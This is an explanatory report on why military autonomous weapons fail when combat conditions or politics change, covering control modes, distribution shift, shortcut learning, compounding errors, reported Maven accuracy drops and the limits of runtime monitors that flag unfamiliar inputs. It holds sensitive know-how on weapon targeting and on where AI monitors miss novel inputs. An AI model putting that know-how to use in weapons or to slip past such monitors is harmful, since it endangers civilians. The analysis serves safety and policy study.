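# How military autonomous systems fail when combat conditions or politics change

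## What military autonomous systems do and what counts as failure

A military autonomous system is a machine that carries out a military task on its own once a person has activated it. The task may be nonviolent, such as flying supplies to a forward post or searching a harbour for mines. An autonomous weapon is a system that selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Armed forces want such weapons mainly because they react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to the operator.

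When an operator hands a task to a machine, the machine may not do it as the operator intended. Scharre (2016) describes this risk in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS. A weapon that passed its tests can still fail in this way in war. It may misjudge conditions unlike those in which its makers trained and tested it. Or it may follow its crew's instructions exactly, even though a ceasefire or some other political change has since made the action wrong.

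### From sensor to action

Most autonomous weapons detect an object, classify it, decide whether to attack it, and then act. On a drone built to attack tanks, detection software marks the patches of each camera image that may contain an object. Classification software then gives each patch a score for every category, say 0.92 for "tank", 0.06 for "lorry" and 0.02 for everything else. The decision software compares the top score with a threshold and checks a few other conditions, such as whether the object is inside the assigned area. If the object passes, guidance software steers the drone into it. These steps repeat many times a second, so the drone can follow a moving vehicle.

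Each step uses only what the previous step passes on. If the classifier gives a tractor a score of 0.92 for "tank", the decision step receives that score with no indication that the vehicle is a tractor. The chain also contains only the quantities its designers included. For example, a system that identifies vehicles by their shape in camera images has no information about whether two governments signed a truce that morning.

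A person can take over any of these steps, but whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines "target selection" as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. As long as an operator makes that selection, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, even if software finds, tracks and ranks targets and steers the weapon in its final approach.

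Engineers can build the steps by writing rules or by training a program on data. For example, a weapon that hunts radars can store a list of the frequencies and pulse patterns of known enemy radars, and its code compares each incoming signal with the list. An engineer can read the rule and work out what it will do with a given signal. To train a neural network instead, developers collect thousands of pictures, label each one ("tank", "lorry"), and run a procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The program contains no written rule for what a tank looks like. The developers can measure how often the network is right on a set of test pictures, but they can much less easily tell which features of a picture produce the answer. If nearly all the tanks in the training pictures stood on open ground, the network may partly rely on open ground to identify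 a tank.

Many weapons would combine the two, using a learned classifier within written limits on area and time. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes static systems, which learn from a fixed body of data, from continual-learning systems, which keep updating on new data after deployment. Most learned systems are static. Continual-learning weapons pose an additional problem for testers, because new data may change the system within a week of certification.

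Systems that follow written rules and systems that learn from data are both brittle, Scharre's term for working well within a range of conditions and failing abruptly outside it. A soldier who sees something odd can consider the purpose of the instructions, but a machine has only the instructions themselves or the patterns in its training data.

### Three kinds of human control

Scharre sorts autonomous operation into three kinds, according to what a person can do while the machine is running. They are easiest to see in weapons that have been in service for decades.

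In semi-autonomous operation, as Scharre describes it, the machine performs a task, then waits for a person's approval before it continues. An anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar transmissions, fits this description only loosely. An aircrew detects an enemy radar, selects it as the target and fires, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way without anyone's further approval. The Department of Defense classes homing munitions of this type as semi-autonomous because an operator chose the target. It relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on.

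In supervised operation, the machine acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can stop it. Air-defence batteries such as the American Patriot can work this way. In automatic mode, the Patriot's computer engages incoming missiles unless the crew intervenes, because a salvo may leave the crew only seconds to respond. The Department exempts supervised weapons from its special senior review when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against such attacks and fire only at objects, not people. The crew's ability to intervene is limited, though. Scharre points out that they need time to notice a problem and work out what to do, and on a remote system the signal may also arrive late.

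In fully autonomous operation, nobody can observe the machine and intervene in time. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a radar to dive on. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) dates this ability to the early 1990s and says the Harpy was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. An anti-radiation missile also homes on radar signals, but its crew picks a particular radar. The Harpy's crew picks an area and a type of signal, so the target can be a radar that nobody knew about at launch.

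(The Pentagon's own label, "autonomous weapon system", covers the supervised battery as well as the Harpy, which causes some confusion in public debate.)

The three differ in practice in how long a machine can go on doing the wrong thing before a person corrects or stops it. The longer that is, the more harm the machine could do, which Scharre calls its damage potential. The same hardware can operate under different kinds of control. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in while the drone runs the whole mission. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites, an operator has to approve each attack. Changing that procedure would move the Altius to another class without any change to the aircraft.

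### What counts as failure

Scharre defines failure as a loss of effective control, meaning that the system no longer behaves as its operator intends. To have effective control, the operator must be able to predict what the system will do in its operating environment, including where it will go wrong, and correct it when it does.

A weapon can fail under this definition without any part breaking. The standard is what people intended the weapon to do, not law or morality, which Scharre leaves for other work. If a commander deliberately sends a weapon against civilians and it hits them, the commander has committed a crime, but the weapon has not failed in this sense. An air-defence battery that never fired could also fail, because its crew intends it to shoot missiles down.

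The Department of Defense defines failure more narrowly, as a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The causes it lists include coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Under this definition, one could argue that a Harpy-like weapon that destroys an enemy radar an hour after a truce has not failed, because it performed as designed.

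A second term in the directive, "unintended engagement", covers most of this gap. It means the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of US operations. This includes collateral damage beyond levels consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's standing orders on when it may fire) and the commander's intent (the purpose behind an order). The Department asks for the risk of such engagements to be kept to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to zero, and adds that it is not asking for a weapon that never engages anything.

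The definition leaves open whether a system's behaviour should be compared with what its operators intended at launch or at the moment of attack. Suppose a crew launches a radar-hunting munition at noon, a truce begins at one, and the munition destroys a radar at two. The crew intended to hit radars in that area when they launched it, but by two nobody on their side did. The moment of attack is the better reading, because commander's intent concerns the purpose of an order and a truce can end that purpose. Scharre's wording, in which a system "no longer" behaves as intended, also supports this reading, because a system can stop behaving as intended when only the intention has changed.

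Intentions can go out of date without any political change. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a particular formation that an operator has selected, but selecting a general class of targets, or even one model of tank, does not qualify. Drones that search the area for any tank are therefore no longer semi-autonomous, as they were when the brigade launched them, and it is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers what they do.

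These definitions come from the directive's January 2023 text. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Just Security reports that the Pentagon had 90 days to do so, a period that ended in early September.

### Four causes of failure

A weapon can depart from its operator's intention for at least four reasons, and the same wreckage may result from any of them.

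- A part breaks or the software has a bug: a steering fin jams, and a missile aimed at a bunker hits the house beside it.
- The system makes an ordinary error in familiar conditions: on a clear day, over terrain that its developers used in training, a classifier takes a lorry for a tank, as it did in 3 of every 100 test pictures.
- Unfamiliar conditions cause the error: the same classifier, trained on summer pictures, meets its first heavy snowfall and scores snow-covered farm machines as tanks.
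- The system correctly carries out an instruction that no longer fits: a loitering munition with orders to destroy radars in a sector finds one and destroys it after a ceasefire has begun.

Engineers deal with a jammed fin or a bug by finding the fault and repairing it. They can't repair ordinary errors the same way, but testers can count them. If the classifier is wrong 3 times in 100 and is likely to judge 200 vehicles, the commander should expect about 6 mistakes and can decide whether the mission is worth them.

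This arithmetic doesn't hold in snow, because the rate of 3 in 100 was measured on summer pictures. The true rate in snow might be 5 or 60 in 100, and the commander may not even know that the old figure no longer applies. In the ceasefire case, there is no error to count. The munition detected a real radar, classified it correctly and hit it, and an engineer who checked its log would find every step in order. The strike was a failure because the munition's instructions no longer fit the situation. Scharre says of automation in general that whether it helps or maddens its user depends on whether its programmed task was "the right thing at that point in time".

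Some real incidents will fit more than one category. An enemy who paints decoys is deliberately creating unfamiliar conditions, and a bug may appear only in weather that nobody tested. The distinction still matters for choosing remedies, since better training images would not help the munition that did not respond to the ceasefire, and a recall signal would not help a classifier recognize objects in snow.

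### How far machines choose their own targets in late 2026

In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons generally did not exist, with the long-standing exceptions of radar-hunting weapons and supervised defences. Ten years later it is less clear whether that is still true, and much of the evidence for change is weak.

Drones that keep flying without a live human link have become fairly common in Ukraine, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones were semi-autonomous. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the signal.

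Just Security found no report of the United States using an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct official statement that none is in use. A Pentagon official said in June 2026 that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (NDTV, citing Bloomberg). The same article describes a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, which foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future war may require completely autonomous ones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes December 2026 guidance for setting up a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The planned command shows that the Pentagon is preparing for autonomous warfare, but it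 is not evidence that US weapons choose targets now.

Most claims of full autonomy in combat come from the war in Ukraine. The best known became public on 10 June 2026 and concerns a test from around mid-2024. Ten Ukrainian quadcopters reportedly flew to the front near Chasiv Yar, cut their communications link, switched to what their developer called "Terminator mode", and searched for and attacked targets with no person involved in the final choice. The only source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the drone maker Aero Center, and Kyiv has not confirmed his account. Ukraine officially says it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without a human.

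Even by Kokhanovskyy's account, nobody watched the attack. *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, a report on the same test by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, adds that people later flew piloted drones over the area and saw a couple of dead Russian soldiers. The developers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. The agency calls the test a one-off and notes that it is unclear how the drones compared with human pilots at choosing and hitting targets. The report is therefore poor evidence of how well the drones worked, though it is decent evidence that someone was willing to try such an attack in 2024.

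Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous, in February 2025. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays New York Times reporting on a July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia that killed three people. Whether Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacked autonomously in Libya is still disputed. A 2021 United Nations report described attacks without a data connection to an operator, but the manufacturer denies that the drone is fully autonomous.

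Such disputes are hard to settle from outside. As Small Wars Journal notes, a drone that works without a data link may leave no operator's log or video, the records an investigator would need to establish whether a person or a program picked the target.

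## Conditions that differ from the training and test data

A classifier trained on summer pictures may do much worse in snow because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions that produced the training or test data and the conditions of use. Basic probability theory is enough to distinguish several kinds of shift and to estimate how much some of them worsen performance.

### Three kinds of shift

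Let x be an input, such as a camera image of a vehicle, and let y be the right answer for it, such as "military" or "civilian". The developers' data consist of pairs of x and y that behave like random draws from a probability distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of each pair in the places where the developers collected data. When soldiers use the system, the pairs come from another distribution, Q(x, y). Standard methods of training and testing assume that Q equals P. A distribution shift is any difference between the two.

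*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) classifies shifts by the part of the distribution that changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, so Q(x) differs from P(x), but the probability of each answer given the input stays the same, so Q(y | x) equals P(y | x). For example, a tank under a foot of snow is still a tank, but in the image it has a rounded white outline, and the training set may contain nothing like it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists other causes of shifts, such as a blurred camera, a sensor mount that has begun to vibrate, and users who take a system somewhere its designers never planned for.

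In a label shift, each answer becomes more or less common, but the images that go with each answer look as they did before. Q(y) differs from P(y), while Q(x | y) equals P(x | y). Suppose developers train a drone on pictures in which half the vehicles are military, and a brigade then sends it over a town full of civilian traffic. The cars look like the cars in the training pictures and the tanks look like the tanks. There are just far more cars. (Hodge and colleagues also use the term for the arrival of a new class, such as a type of vehicle that nobody had labelled.)

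In a concept shift, the right answer changes for the same input, so Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x). *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of a change in military uniforms. If a friendly militia now wears a camouflage pattern that the enemy used to wear, the right answer changes for the same picture of a man with a rifle. A ceasefire can also change the right answer for the same picture.

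Real shifts often combine several types. A winter offensive into a town brings both snow and civilian traffic, and new uniforms may also have patterns that appeared in no training picture. An "out-of-distribution (OOD) input" usually means one so unlike the training data that measured performance is a poor guide to how the system will handle it, though Sinha and colleagues note that the term has no generally agreed definition. They also point out that a model can do badly on a rare input even when P and Q are identical, because the finite training set held few examples of it.

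### What a test score covers

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest, and count the mistakes on the part they set aside. This estimates the probability that the system gives a wrong answer on a new example from the same distribution, P. With 10,000 independent test pictures, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. A classifier that gets 3% of those pictures wrong very probably gets less than 4.4% of all pictures of the same kind wrong.

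This guarantee does not extend to Q, because none of the test pictures came from Q. Suppose a fifth of the pictures in a new theatre of war show snow, the test set had none, and nothing else has changed. The overall error rate is then 0.8 × 3% plus 0.2 × the error rate in snow. Since the error rate in snow could be between 0 and 100%, the overall rate could be between 2.4% and 22.4%. Testing on another million pictures without snow would make the 3% estimate more precise, but the range would still be 20 points wide.

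Even a few relevant pictures help a lot in forecasting a classifier's error rate. Sinha and colleagues describe reweighting as the most basic technique for covariate shift. Engineers give each test picture more or less weight according to how common its kind will be in use. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 test pictures show snow, and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong and 3% of the others. If planners expect snow in half the pictures, the forecast error is half of 30% plus half of 3%, or 16.5%. But the snow error rate comes from only 100 pictures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%. The forecast also assumes that snow in the test set resembles snow at the front. Reweighting can't help if the test set has no snow pictures.

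*Benchmark II* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), a report on a 2025 conference at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes three kinds of testing and warns that they are not interchangeable. Reliability testing checks whether a system meets its claimed performance, robustness testing uses inputs that differ from the training distribution, and security testing examines deliberate attacks. In the terms used here, a reliability test on held-out data measures the error under P, and a robustness test samples some chosen alternatives to P. Those alternatives help only if they resemble the Q that soldiers later encounter.

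An operating envelope, the stated set of conditions for which a system is approved, may not solve this problem. Hodge and colleagues explain that people write the envelope, while the trained model covers only what the data taught it, so there can be gaps between the two. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market, which may still fail on a rare European sign inside its envelope because few training images showed one. Likewise, a weapon approved for "northern Europe, all seasons" may have been trained on almost no pictures from January.

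### The same detector in three places

Label shift is easy to underestimate because it can ruin a weapon's results even when every number in the test report is still correct. Suppose a detector that finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones examines 1,000 vehicles in each of three settings.

| Setting | Military vehicles present | Military vehicles selected | Civilian vehicles selected | Selections that are right |
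|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the vehicles are military, clear weather | 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 1 in 50 is military, clear weather | 20 | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 1 in 50 is military, snow raises false alarms to 10% | 20 | 19 | 98 | 16% |

The general formula is

share right = m × d / (m × d + (1 − m) × f)

where m is the share of vehicles that are military, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Between the first setting and the second, only m changes. The detector still finds 95% of military vehicles and still flags 2% of civilian ones, so an inspector who retested it would find nothing wrong. Yet about half of the vehicles it selects are now civilian, because 2% of 980 is about as many as 95% of 20.

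In the third setting, snow adds a covariate shift, and about five of every six vehicles the detector selects are civilian. This figure assumes that snow does not lower the detection rate, though it would probably hide some tanks. If the detection rate fell to 60%, the detector would find 12 of the 20 military vehicles, and only 11% of its selections would be military.

For 95% of its selections to be right in the town in clear weather, the detector could raise only one false alarm among the 980 civilian vehicles, a rate of about 0.1%. A false-alarm rate that looks excellent on a balanced test set can therefore be 20 times too high for a town.

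Engineers can correct for label shift if they know the new mix of military and civilian vehicles. Suppose the detector gives a vehicle a score of 0.92 for "military", and that this score was an accurate probability when half the vehicles were military. The odds were then 92 to 8, or 11.5 to 1. In the town, only 1 vehicle in 50 is military, so the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are 11.5 to 49, a probability of about 19%, but a weapon that attacks at a score of 0.9 would still attack this vehicle if it used the uncorrected score. The correction takes one line of code, but somebody has to supply the mix of vehicles in the town, which may change within hours as people flee or return. The correction also doesn't account for the snow, which changes how the vehicles look.

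### Shortcuts

A covariate shift often causes errors because the network has learned what machine-learning researchers call a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection with it. The network can learn any feature that helps it match the labels. When a tank fills only a few dozen pixels, the ground around it may be much easier to detect than the shape of its turret.

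Suppose that 90% of the tanks in a training set stand on open ground and 90% of the lorries stand on roads. A classifier that used only the ground to tell them apart would be right 90% of the time. It would also score about 90% on the test set, because a random split gives the test set the same mixture of tanks, lorries and terrain. If the front then moved into a town where 90% of the tanks stood on roads and 90% of the lorries were parked on open lots, the same classifier would be right 10% of the time, even though the vehicles looked the same as before.

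A real network would more likely use both the vehicle's shape and the terrain. How far its accuracy falls when the terrain changes would then depend on how heavily it relies on terrain, and nobody can work out the size of that drop from the test score.

Sinha and colleagues describe the same problem in household robots. A robot may learn to identify cooking items partly by their background, because they usually appear in kitchens, and then fail to recognize a pan on a sofa. They report that larger and more varied training sets, along with deliberate alterations to the training images, often bring the biggest improvements. Developers could paste the same tank into images of fields, streets and car parks until terrain no longer predicts the correct label. This works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of, and the training set may contain others, such as the camera angle, the time of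 day or the dust that moving armour raises.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a video of an October 2020 sales demonstration in which an executive of a military sensor company boasted that its algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. Nobody outside the company can say whether a shortcut caused the error, and a single video can't establish an error rate. But it does show that skill at telling military from civilian vehicles need not carry over to telling a person from a tree, which any soldier would find easier.

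### Errors that compound

The calculations so far treat each picture as an independent sample, but a moving robot's actions affect what its camera records next. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should evaluate how the whole robot performs when its learned models run in a feedback loop, as well as each model's accuracy on independent samples.

Suppose a drone has learned to follow a road by imitating human pilots. The pilots were skilled and kept the aircraft over the road, so the training data contain almost no views from 40 metres off to one side. In use, the drone makes a small steering error and drifts. Its view is now slightly unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next steering command less reliable and may carry the drone further off. A human pilot would look for the road and turn back, but the training data contain no examples of this because the pilots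 never needed to do it.

Suppose a flight lasts 100 steps and the drone makes a steering error in 1% of steps while it is in familiar conditions. If errors had no effect on later steps, the average flight would contain one error. In the worst case, the first error takes the drone into conditions where every later command is also wrong. An error at step 10 then makes 91 steps wrong, and the average flight contains about 37 wrong steps. Doubling the flight to 200 steps doubles the average number of independent errors to two, but roughly triples the worst-case average to about 114 wrong steps. While errors are still rare, the worst-case total grows roughly with the square of the flight's length.

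Most drones would fall somewhere between these cases. A drone may drift back over the road by luck. Developers can also fly it off course on purpose, have a person label the right correction, and add those examples to the training set. But they can do this only for the wrong turns the drone takes in their own test area.

A weapon's attack also changes the scene. The first hit may fill a street with smoke, set vehicles on fire and bring people running to help the wounded. If the weapon, or another in the same swarm, then searches for a second target, it has to classify images of this changed scene. A training set of intact vehicles on a quiet test range would match those images poorly.

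The machine itself can also change. Sinha and colleagues mention a delivery drone whose worn actuators gradually make its learned model of its own motion dangerously inaccurate. A propeller bent by a near miss would do the same in a second.

A machine's errors can also reach people who never see the original data. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote UNIDIR's main study of the subject, gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as having very few civilians. Soldiers who act on this assessment might not know it was wrong, and in a fast-moving situation they might have no time to check.

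### Conditions that the authors of rules never considered

Systems that don't learn from data can also fail in conditions that differ from those in their tests. In February 2007, six American F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Japan on the F-22's first overseas deployment. When they crossed the International Date Line, their navigation systems, fuel systems and some of their communications failed. The pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Programmers corrected the software within about two days, and the jets completed the journey.

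The F-22's software consisted of written instructions, so it had no training distribution. But its developers had considered and tested only certain conditions, and crossing the International Date Line was evidently not among them. The crossing can cause a simple arithmetic error. A position just east of the line has a longitude of 179.9 degrees west, and one just west of it has a longitude of 179.9 degrees east. A program that stores these as −179.9 and +179.9 and subtracts one from the other gets a change of 359.8 degrees instead of 0.2. Hodge and colleagues mention a similarly mundane fault, in which one software module reports temperature in Celsius to a system that expects Fahrenheit.

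The date line was a well-known condition, marked on every map of the Pacific. The F-22s failed together because they carried the same software. A commander who sends six pilots can hope that at least one will notice a mistake, but running the same program on six aircraft adds no such protection.

Rule-based software is easier to correct than a neural network. Once a fault appears, programmers can find the responsible lines, correct them and test the correction under the condition that caused the fault. A developer who learns that a neural network fails in snow can add snow pictures to the training data and retrain it, but retraining changes parameters throughout the network, so the developer has to check that it still works in all other conditions.

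### Measured drops

The best-known public figures on how well a military recognition system works in bad weather are for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects of military interest in drone and satellite imagery. People review what Maven finds, so it is not an autonomous weapon. It began in 2017 and reportedly started from a commercial image-recognition algorithm that was readily available online (Afina and Mannsperger).

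In 2024, The Kyiv Independent reported, citing Bloomberg, that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60% and dropped to 30% in snow.

These numbers come from press reports, not a published test, so they deserve some caution. Part of the drop may be due to snow making tanks harder for anyone to see, rather than to a gap in Maven's training, so the soldiers' own score in snow would be a useful comparison. The numbers also cover only the detection rate, the 95% in the worked example. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate what share of the vehicles Maven identified as tanks were tanks. The figures do support the conclusion that a change of weather alone can halve the performance of a working military system.

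They are also old. More recent reporting has mostly described Maven's output. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which draws on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, puts its capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. At the same error rate, that increase would mean five times as many errors. Manson also warns that the ability to cross-check targets is declining as the process speeds up.

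Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A companion article for the monitoring group Airwars, *Maven's dawn*, covers the system's early use in Somalia. The software did not necessarily cause the rise in deaths, since rules and policies on strikes can change over the same period. Still, the finding weakens any assumption that the military's wide use of Maven means it has become accurate in the field.

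Speakers at the UNIDIR conference described a civilian example, a public-health forecasting system that was highly accurate at first but later overestimated cases by 140%, although nobody had attacked it. Its users eventually abandoned it.

Self-driving cars are a less exact comparison. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) describes an analysis of San Francisco crash reports that identified four general types of crash, listing missed detections first. Most American development and deployment of these cars has taken place in San Francisco, so the developers presumably have more data on its streets than on almost any others. The cars' failures there therefore cannot all be due to unfamiliar conditions. If detectors still miss things in a city their makers know this well, there is little reason to expect them to do better on a front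 where no one has collected footage.

### Why data from the battlefield are always incomplete

Armed forces find it difficult to collect better data, a problem that UNIDIR studied in *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021). According to the report, the data that an autonomous system gathers in use must be complete, relevant, accurate, and aligned with the data its makers used for development and testing. A drone has incomplete data when smoke obscures its camera's view, and inaccurate data when it takes its position from a false signal. If a drone was trained on summer images, a clear view of a snowy road gives it complete and accurate data that are not aligned with its training set.

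According to Holland Michel, war works against all four because it is harsh, dynamic, complex and adversarial. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023) lists examples such as dust, smoke, vibration, camouflage and worn sensors, as well as enemy jamming and unexpected enemy tactics. One speaker at the UNIDIR conference said the conditions in which military AI has to work include weather, the seasons and terrain that conflict has transformed. A town that developers photographed before a war may have no roofs a month into it, so even accurate pictures of the right place can go out of date.

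Armies can record data during a war, but they deploy their machines to fight or scout, not to collect training data. Deng points out that a drone at high altitude collects only views from steep angles, which may be largely irrelevant to a drone that flies low. Someone also has to label the data. In a survey of American defence staff that Deng cites, only 32% of civilians and 13% of active-duty personnel said that their agency had the systems to label data effectively. Afina and Mannsperger report that, in the Dutch defence ministry's experience, roles and rules for managing data take up about 80% of the effort of making an AI system work.

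Synthetic data, meaning images or other records that a computer generates, can fill some of these gaps. Deng gives the example of a system that looks for people on roofs during a flood. Such scenes are rare, so there are few real pictures, but a simulation can produce thousands. A developer could do the same with tanks in snow. Deng cautions that simulations have trouble fully reproducing real-world physics, which matters if a classifier depends on exactly how light scatters off wet snow. Simulations also contain only conditions that their makers thought to include, and a speaker quoted by Breaking Defense said that in a war "we're almost certain to see weird things we've never seen before". For example, a simulation would include a tank under a home-made shed of sheet metal only if a developer had thought of it.

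Holland Michel concludes that autonomous systems will inevitably have some failures that no one can anticipate, which he calls "known unknowns". In the press release for the study (UNIDIR, 2021), he goes further and says that autonomous systems are unique among complex weapons in having failure modes that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" seems too strong, given the F-22s, and so does "unforeseeable" if it covers every case. Snow in a Ukrainian winter is foreseeable, for example, and testers can measure how it affects a system. The claim that failures are unforeseeable is more convincing about details, such as which harmless object a classifier will mistake for a target under a particular combination of light, damage and weather.

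Popular Science compares an error found in testing with one that testing missed. If tests have shown that a targeting camera sometimes mistakes trees for people, soldiers know to watch for that mistake near trees. If an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several radiators for a group of people, and no test included radiators, the soldiers may have no reason to doubt the machine until after the shooting.

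## Why a system may not notice that conditions are new

A weapon that fails in snow would be less dangerous if it could flag snow as a new condition, so that its operators could take over or its software could hold fire. Most classifiers don't flag new conditions. They output a score for each class they were trained to recognize, and the top score can be high even for an object unlike anything in the training data.

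### Forced choice and calibration

The last layer of a typical classifier computes a raw score for each class. A formula called softmax turns these raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and engineers usually read the largest one as the classifier's confidence. With two classes, "tank" and "lorry", and raw scores t and l, the formula is

confidence in "tank" = e^t / (e^t + e^l)

Suppose a classifier has two classes, "tank" and one other, and no way to answer "neither". A picture of a tank gets raw scores of 5 for "tank" and 1 for the other class, which gives a confidence in "tank" of about 98%. The camera then passes over a hay baler, which has few features of either class, and the raw scores are −5 and −9. The confidence in "tank" is again about 98%, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two scores.

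A new object can also get a high raw score. If the network is trained only to separate tanks from lorries, it may rely on tracks and ignore most other features. A tracked excavator would then score like a tank. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs. It may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that has some feature that separates cats from dogs, because its training never required it to tell aeroplanes from animals.

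Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, about 900 of them are correct. A well-calibrated system can still be useless. A program that gave every vehicle a 50% chance of being a tank would be perfectly calibrated on a test set that was half tanks, but it couldn't tell tanks from other vehicles. Like an error rate, calibration measured on test pictures may not hold in other conditions. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, summarise an earlier experiment in which both accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores fell when researchers rotated or moved the images.

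### The Air Force's missile detector

The US Air Force found that an experimental target-recognition program was far more confident than it was accurate. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The program first received data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

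Simpson gave round numbers and did not say how many images were tested. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account does not show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the angle. He blamed the training data and not the algorithm, but the data explains only part of the failure. Training on pictures from above would probably have made the program more accurate at that angle, but it would not have given the program a way to report that another view was unfamiliar.

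Researchers who work on recognizing military vehicles in radar images treat changes in viewing angle as a standard difficulty. One test in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) uses training images of three vehicle types taken at 17 degrees and test images taken at 15, 30 and 45 degrees. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) includes two familiar vehicle types at an unusually high angle, where shorter radar shadows may change how the vehicles look. A review of the field, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), lists coping with unseen imaging conditions among the requirements for such systems.

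### How monitors look for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether a system is still in conditions it can handle. Most monitors compute a number for each input and raise an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. Developers can use at least four kinds of number.

The simplest monitor uses the classifier's confidence scores to detect novel pictures. Developers run the classifier on familiar pictures, find a threshold that 95% of them exceed, and treat anything below it as novel. This takes almost no extra computing, and Li and colleagues say that it remains competitive with more elaborate methods. But when they tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, monitors based on confidence scores or close variants also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the novel ones.

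A classifier can also have low confidence when a picture is familiar. If a picture shows a tank beside a lorry, the classifier may split its score between them, even though it was trained on plenty of such pictures. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores were barely useful for distinguishing familiar pictures with several objects from pictures of new kinds of object.

**Distance from the training data.** A classifier computes its raw scores from a list of numbers, called features, that summarize the picture. A distance monitor stores the average features of each known class and how much the features vary. It measures how far a new picture's features are from the nearest class average, giving more weight to differences in directions where the training pictures varied little. With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average.

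The hay baler might set off such a monitor, because its features may be unlike those of both tanks and lorries. The excavator might not, because the monitor can use only the features that the classifier has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped heavily with those of the cats. When a random dog picture is paired with a random picture from the familiar classes, the distance score ranks the dog as less familiar only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

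Choosing better features helps only if someone knows in advance what the new conditions will be. When Li and colleagues selected the features that best revealed one set of novel pictures, detection of that set improved by more than ten percentage points on average, but a selection made for one set could worsen detection of others.

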